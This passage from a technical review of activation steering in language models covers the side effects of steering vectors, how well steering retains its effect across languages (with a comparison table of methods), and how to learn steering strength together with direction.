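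SteerScope's 11 measures may also miss many side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built average-difference vectors for up to 52 behaviours in each of three models and scored the replies on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed an average of 22 to 33 others. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions, so the changes came from the specific directions used and not from disturbing the model.

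About 64% of the variation in side effects lay along a single axis, from replies with more initiative and explanation to terse ones. The effects between two behaviours were often asymmetric. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made replies admit more uncertainty, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. The cosine between two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this asymmetry. It explained at most 19% of the variation. A low cosine with the refusal direction also did not indicate that a vector would leave refusals unchanged.

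Ong and colleagues instead used ordinary unsteered text to estimate how a shift at one layer carries forward to later layers, then applied linear probes for each behaviour to the result. For side effects it predicted would be large, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of cases. Someone could use it to choose which side effects to test before steering a model, but it is wrong too often to replace the tests.

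### Prompts in other languages

An edit can also do more damage on inputs unlike those used to tune it. Yang and colleagues ran the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, using the steering strength that had worked best in English. Retention is the average gain in the other four languages divided by the gain in English. The last two columns show how many points the smaller model lost on relevance, which is scored out of 2.

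| Method | Retention, 2B (%) | Retention, 9B (%) | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 100 | 95 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 92 | 96 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LoRA | 92 | 94 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| LoReFT | 79 | 80 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| ReFT-r1 | 66 | 61 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| HyperSteer | 57 | 76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| RePS | 57 | 76 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| DiffMean | 46 | 88 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
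| FLAS | 43 | 70 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Methods usually kept their concept gain when the language changed. On the smaller model, DiffMean's concept gain was 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but its fluency loss grew from 0.26 to 0.58 points and its relevance loss more than doubled. FLAS was the clear exception, as its concept gain fell from 1.06 to 0.47. HyperSteer's drop to 57% also matters for its data efficiency, because training on other concepts does not seem to prepare it for prompts in other languages.

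Retention is a ratio, so, like sample efficiency, it can be high even when the gain is small. The highest retention on the larger model, 123%, was for a vector taken from a linear classifier. Its gain rose from 0.21 to 0.26 points, still less than a quarter of A-PSR's.

### Adjustable strength

Yang and colleagues still see a use for steering, because a user can change its strength continuously and reach stronger effects than the study's main prompt allows. In the English test with full data, A-PSR had the largest gain of any method on each model, at 0.95 and 1.18 points. At low strengths, some edits improved scores they were not meant to affect. On the smaller model, certain vectors slightly raised accuracy on MMLU. Reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain depended on the vectors' direction and did not come from small disturbances alone.

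The advantage in peak effect was less clear on the larger model. A fixed sentence telling the model to include the concept, even where it made no sense, raised concept expression by 1.45 points, compared with 1.41 for A-PSR. But it also reduced relevance more, by 0.51 points compared with 0.20. Continuous control over strength is harder to match with a prompt, but not every steering method had it in SteerScope, which ran LoReFT, like LoRA, at a single strength.

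Adjustable strength also requires data, because someone has to choose the strength. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that this takes hundreds of generated replies for each vector. They learn the strength α together with the direction v, so no search is needed afterwards.

Training α and v together is difficult because the edit depends only on their product, αv. If both grow quickly, the edit explodes, and if one barely changes, training it is pointless. Bao and colleagues worked out how α and v should scale with the model's width d to keep the size of the edit's coordinates steady. One workable choice is to start the coordinates of v at about 1/√d and α at about √d, and to scale their learning rates the same way. The exact values still need a search, but one search for a given layer of a model works for every later concept. Tuning data is then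 needed for each model rather than for each vector, which helps most when there are many concepts to steer.

They also edit only a few tokens of the prompt and none of the reply, so the edit affects the reply only through attention. On AxBench, vectors trained this way did better than vectors added to every token. LoReFT also edits only prompt tokens, and its results in SteerScope partly fit this pattern. On the smaller model, it lost 0.04 points of fluency in English, compared with 0.07 for A-PSR and 0.21 for ReFT-r1. But on the larger model, LoReFT lost 0.13 points and A-PSR lost 0.10.
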